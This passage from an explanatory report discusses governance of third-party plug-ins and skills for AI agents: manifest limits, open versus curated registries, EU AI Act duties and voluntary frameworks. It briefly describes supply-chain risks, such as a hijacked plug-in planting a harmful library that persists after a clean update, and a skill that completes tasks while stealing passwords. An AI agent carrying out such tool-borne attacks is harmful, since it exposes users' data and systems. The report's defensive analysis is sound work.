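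A publisher cannot add a portable list of permissions to the manifest. The format allows ten top-level fields, none for permissions, and a client must report and ignore any other field. A publisher can put permissions in a section for one client, but clients that do not support that section will ignore it. The same applies to hooks, which alter a client's behaviour. A package may therefore do more in one client than in another, so testing it in one does not cover both.

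Version 1.0 can also make it harder to recover from a bad release. Each plug-in has a writable data folder, which the specification recommends for downloaded software libraries and generated code. The client must keep this folder when it updates the plug-in and may keep it after the user uninstalls the plug-in. If an attacker takes over a plug-in and stores a harmful library there, the library remains after the rightful publisher regains control and releases a clean version, and the clean version may load it. Preserving the folder makes sense for ordinary updates, because users would otherwise lose their data, but a security update may need to clear it.

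Kirschner, a core maintainer, defends the narrow scope on the grounds that clients have different security models and the project wants evidence of a shared need before it standardises more. This is a fair argument against a permissions field that no client enforces, since users might mistake it for protection. But publishers can now distribute one package to many clients before those clients have a common way to state or check what the package is allowed to do. API Evangelist reports that the project lists signatures, provenance, the handling of secrets and a trust model among its open questions.

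GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced that all three clients offer the Awesome Copilot marketplace by default. Users may see a built-in marketplace as a recommendation, so a vendor that includes one should accept some responsibility for how it admits and removes plug-ins.

### Open and curated registries

An open registry accepts almost any publisher, while a curated one accepts only extensions that somebody has selected. Open registries can be much larger. The security company UpGuard counts about 57 servers in GitHub's MCP Registry, which it describes as limited to official servers, and more than 3,500 in Smithery, 92% of which it classes as unverified. An unverified server is not necessarily harmful, but users have to check it themselves.

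Supporters of open registries value reuse and choice. A hobbyist who writes a skill for an unusual file format can share it the same day, so others don't have to write it again. A curator with limited time would probably never review it. A curator may also sell its own products and have a reason to exclude competitors. Open admission avoids giving one company that power.

Independent scrutiny is another argument for openness, but only in the sense of public access to the files. Koi found the ClawHavoc skills and Manifold found the misleading names because outsiders could examine the whole catalogue. A registry could select its extensions strictly and still publish all of them for anyone to inspect.

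Curation gives users someone to hold responsible for which tools are admitted, and it spares a small organisation from reviewing code it may not understand. But one mistake by the curator can affect every user, and a curator who approves one version of a tool still has to deal with the next. The tampered Claude Code extension reached people through Cursor's own marketplace, so they had good reason to expect that someone was overseeing it.

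*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that curated skills raised the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. This gives companies a practical reason to keep good human-written skills instead of relying on agents to produce their own. However, the benchmark measures usefulness, not safety, so a skill that helps an agent finish a spreadsheet and also steals a password would score well. The result also does not show whether open or curated registries are better, because "curated" here means that people prepared or selected the skills for the tasks, not that a registry had vetted them.

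A company can combine the two models by choosing extensions from an open registry, reviewing them and copying the approved versions into a registry of its own. Liu recommends curated registries or approved internal repositories for high-trust uses. The company then takes on the curator's duties, including applying security updates promptly. That may be too much work for a consultant with one laptop, who will probably have to rely on somebody else's selection.

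### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act can turn some of these choices into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Using third-party tools does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The consultant's invoicing agent would not normally be high-risk, so she would not need a conformity assessment, the Act's formal check, before or after adding a tool.

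For a high-risk system, the text adopted in 2024 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Adding a tool can qualify, but does not automatically.

Suppose a company uses an approved agent to rank job applicants. Adding a calendar tool that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates probably does not change the ranking or its compliance. The company then adds a tool that searches applicants' social media and feeds the results into the ranking. The new data could affect the system's accuracy and its treatment of different groups, so the system would probably need a new assessment if the provider had not planned for this change. By making a substantial modification,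 the company would also take on a provider's legal duties.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with a third party that supplies tools or components for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. But the 2024 text exempts suppliers who make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many skills in public registries could fall under this exemption. Volunteers then don't need a contract with every company that uses their work, but the provider has to get the information it needs some other way.

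These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even when they apply, the test is unclear about how specific the provider's plan has to be. An assessment of an agent with three named tools clearly does not cover a fourth tool with new powers. A plan that merely allows "additional MCP servers" should count for little, because nobody can assess the effects of unidentified servers.

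### What voluntary frameworks advise

Four other texts cover more kinds of agent but create no legal duties by themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a form of authorisation for each agent. Liu's report offers advice to institutions and regulators, and presents Liu's own views rather than the university's policy.

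| Text | Advice on third-party tools | Does adding a tool call for a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Set policies for third-party software and monitor its risks regularly | Not automatically; the organisation decides |
| OWASP's list | Treat compromised tools and other components as a major risk | The list has no approval procedure to repeat |
| World Economic Forum | List every MCP connection, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it | Yes, with new test evidence and an updated record |
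| Liu | Require provenance data, reviews, versions and integrity checks | In effect yes, if the institution approves each configuration |

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. It lists the people who own the deployment and accept its risks, and which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited. The Forum also gives the clearest trigger for a controlled change, which is any expansion in the agent's tools.

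If the consultant's business adopted this procedure, a tool for late-payment reminders would need its own entry. The entry could let the tool read due dates and write to existing customers, and require its removal if it contacts anyone else. Somebody would then test the agent with the new tool, including how it interacts with the email and accounting tools, and the named owners would sign the revised record. A helper agent could use the tool only if its own profile and the profile of the agent that called it both allowed it. These steps are reasonable for a large company, but a sole trader would be signing off her own work. Writing down the limits might still help her notice a token that grants too much access.

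Liu reaches a similar result by distinguishing approval of the model, approval of the configuration around it and approval of the finished application. The enabled tools belong to the configuration, so approval of the model alone should not cover them. Liu would match the amount of checking to the risk, so a tool that reads public holidays would need less than one that sends payments. Liu also notes that most official instruments do not name this configuration separately, so a general approval may implicitly cover tools that nobody considered.

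Both proposals work best when someone deliberately adds a tool. The World Economic Forum also wants deployers to record every material change and link it to a new evaluation, but deployers cannot do this for a background update or a server change that nobody tells them about. A contract with the invoicing firm could require advance notice, but the publisher of a free skill usually has no contract with the people who install it.
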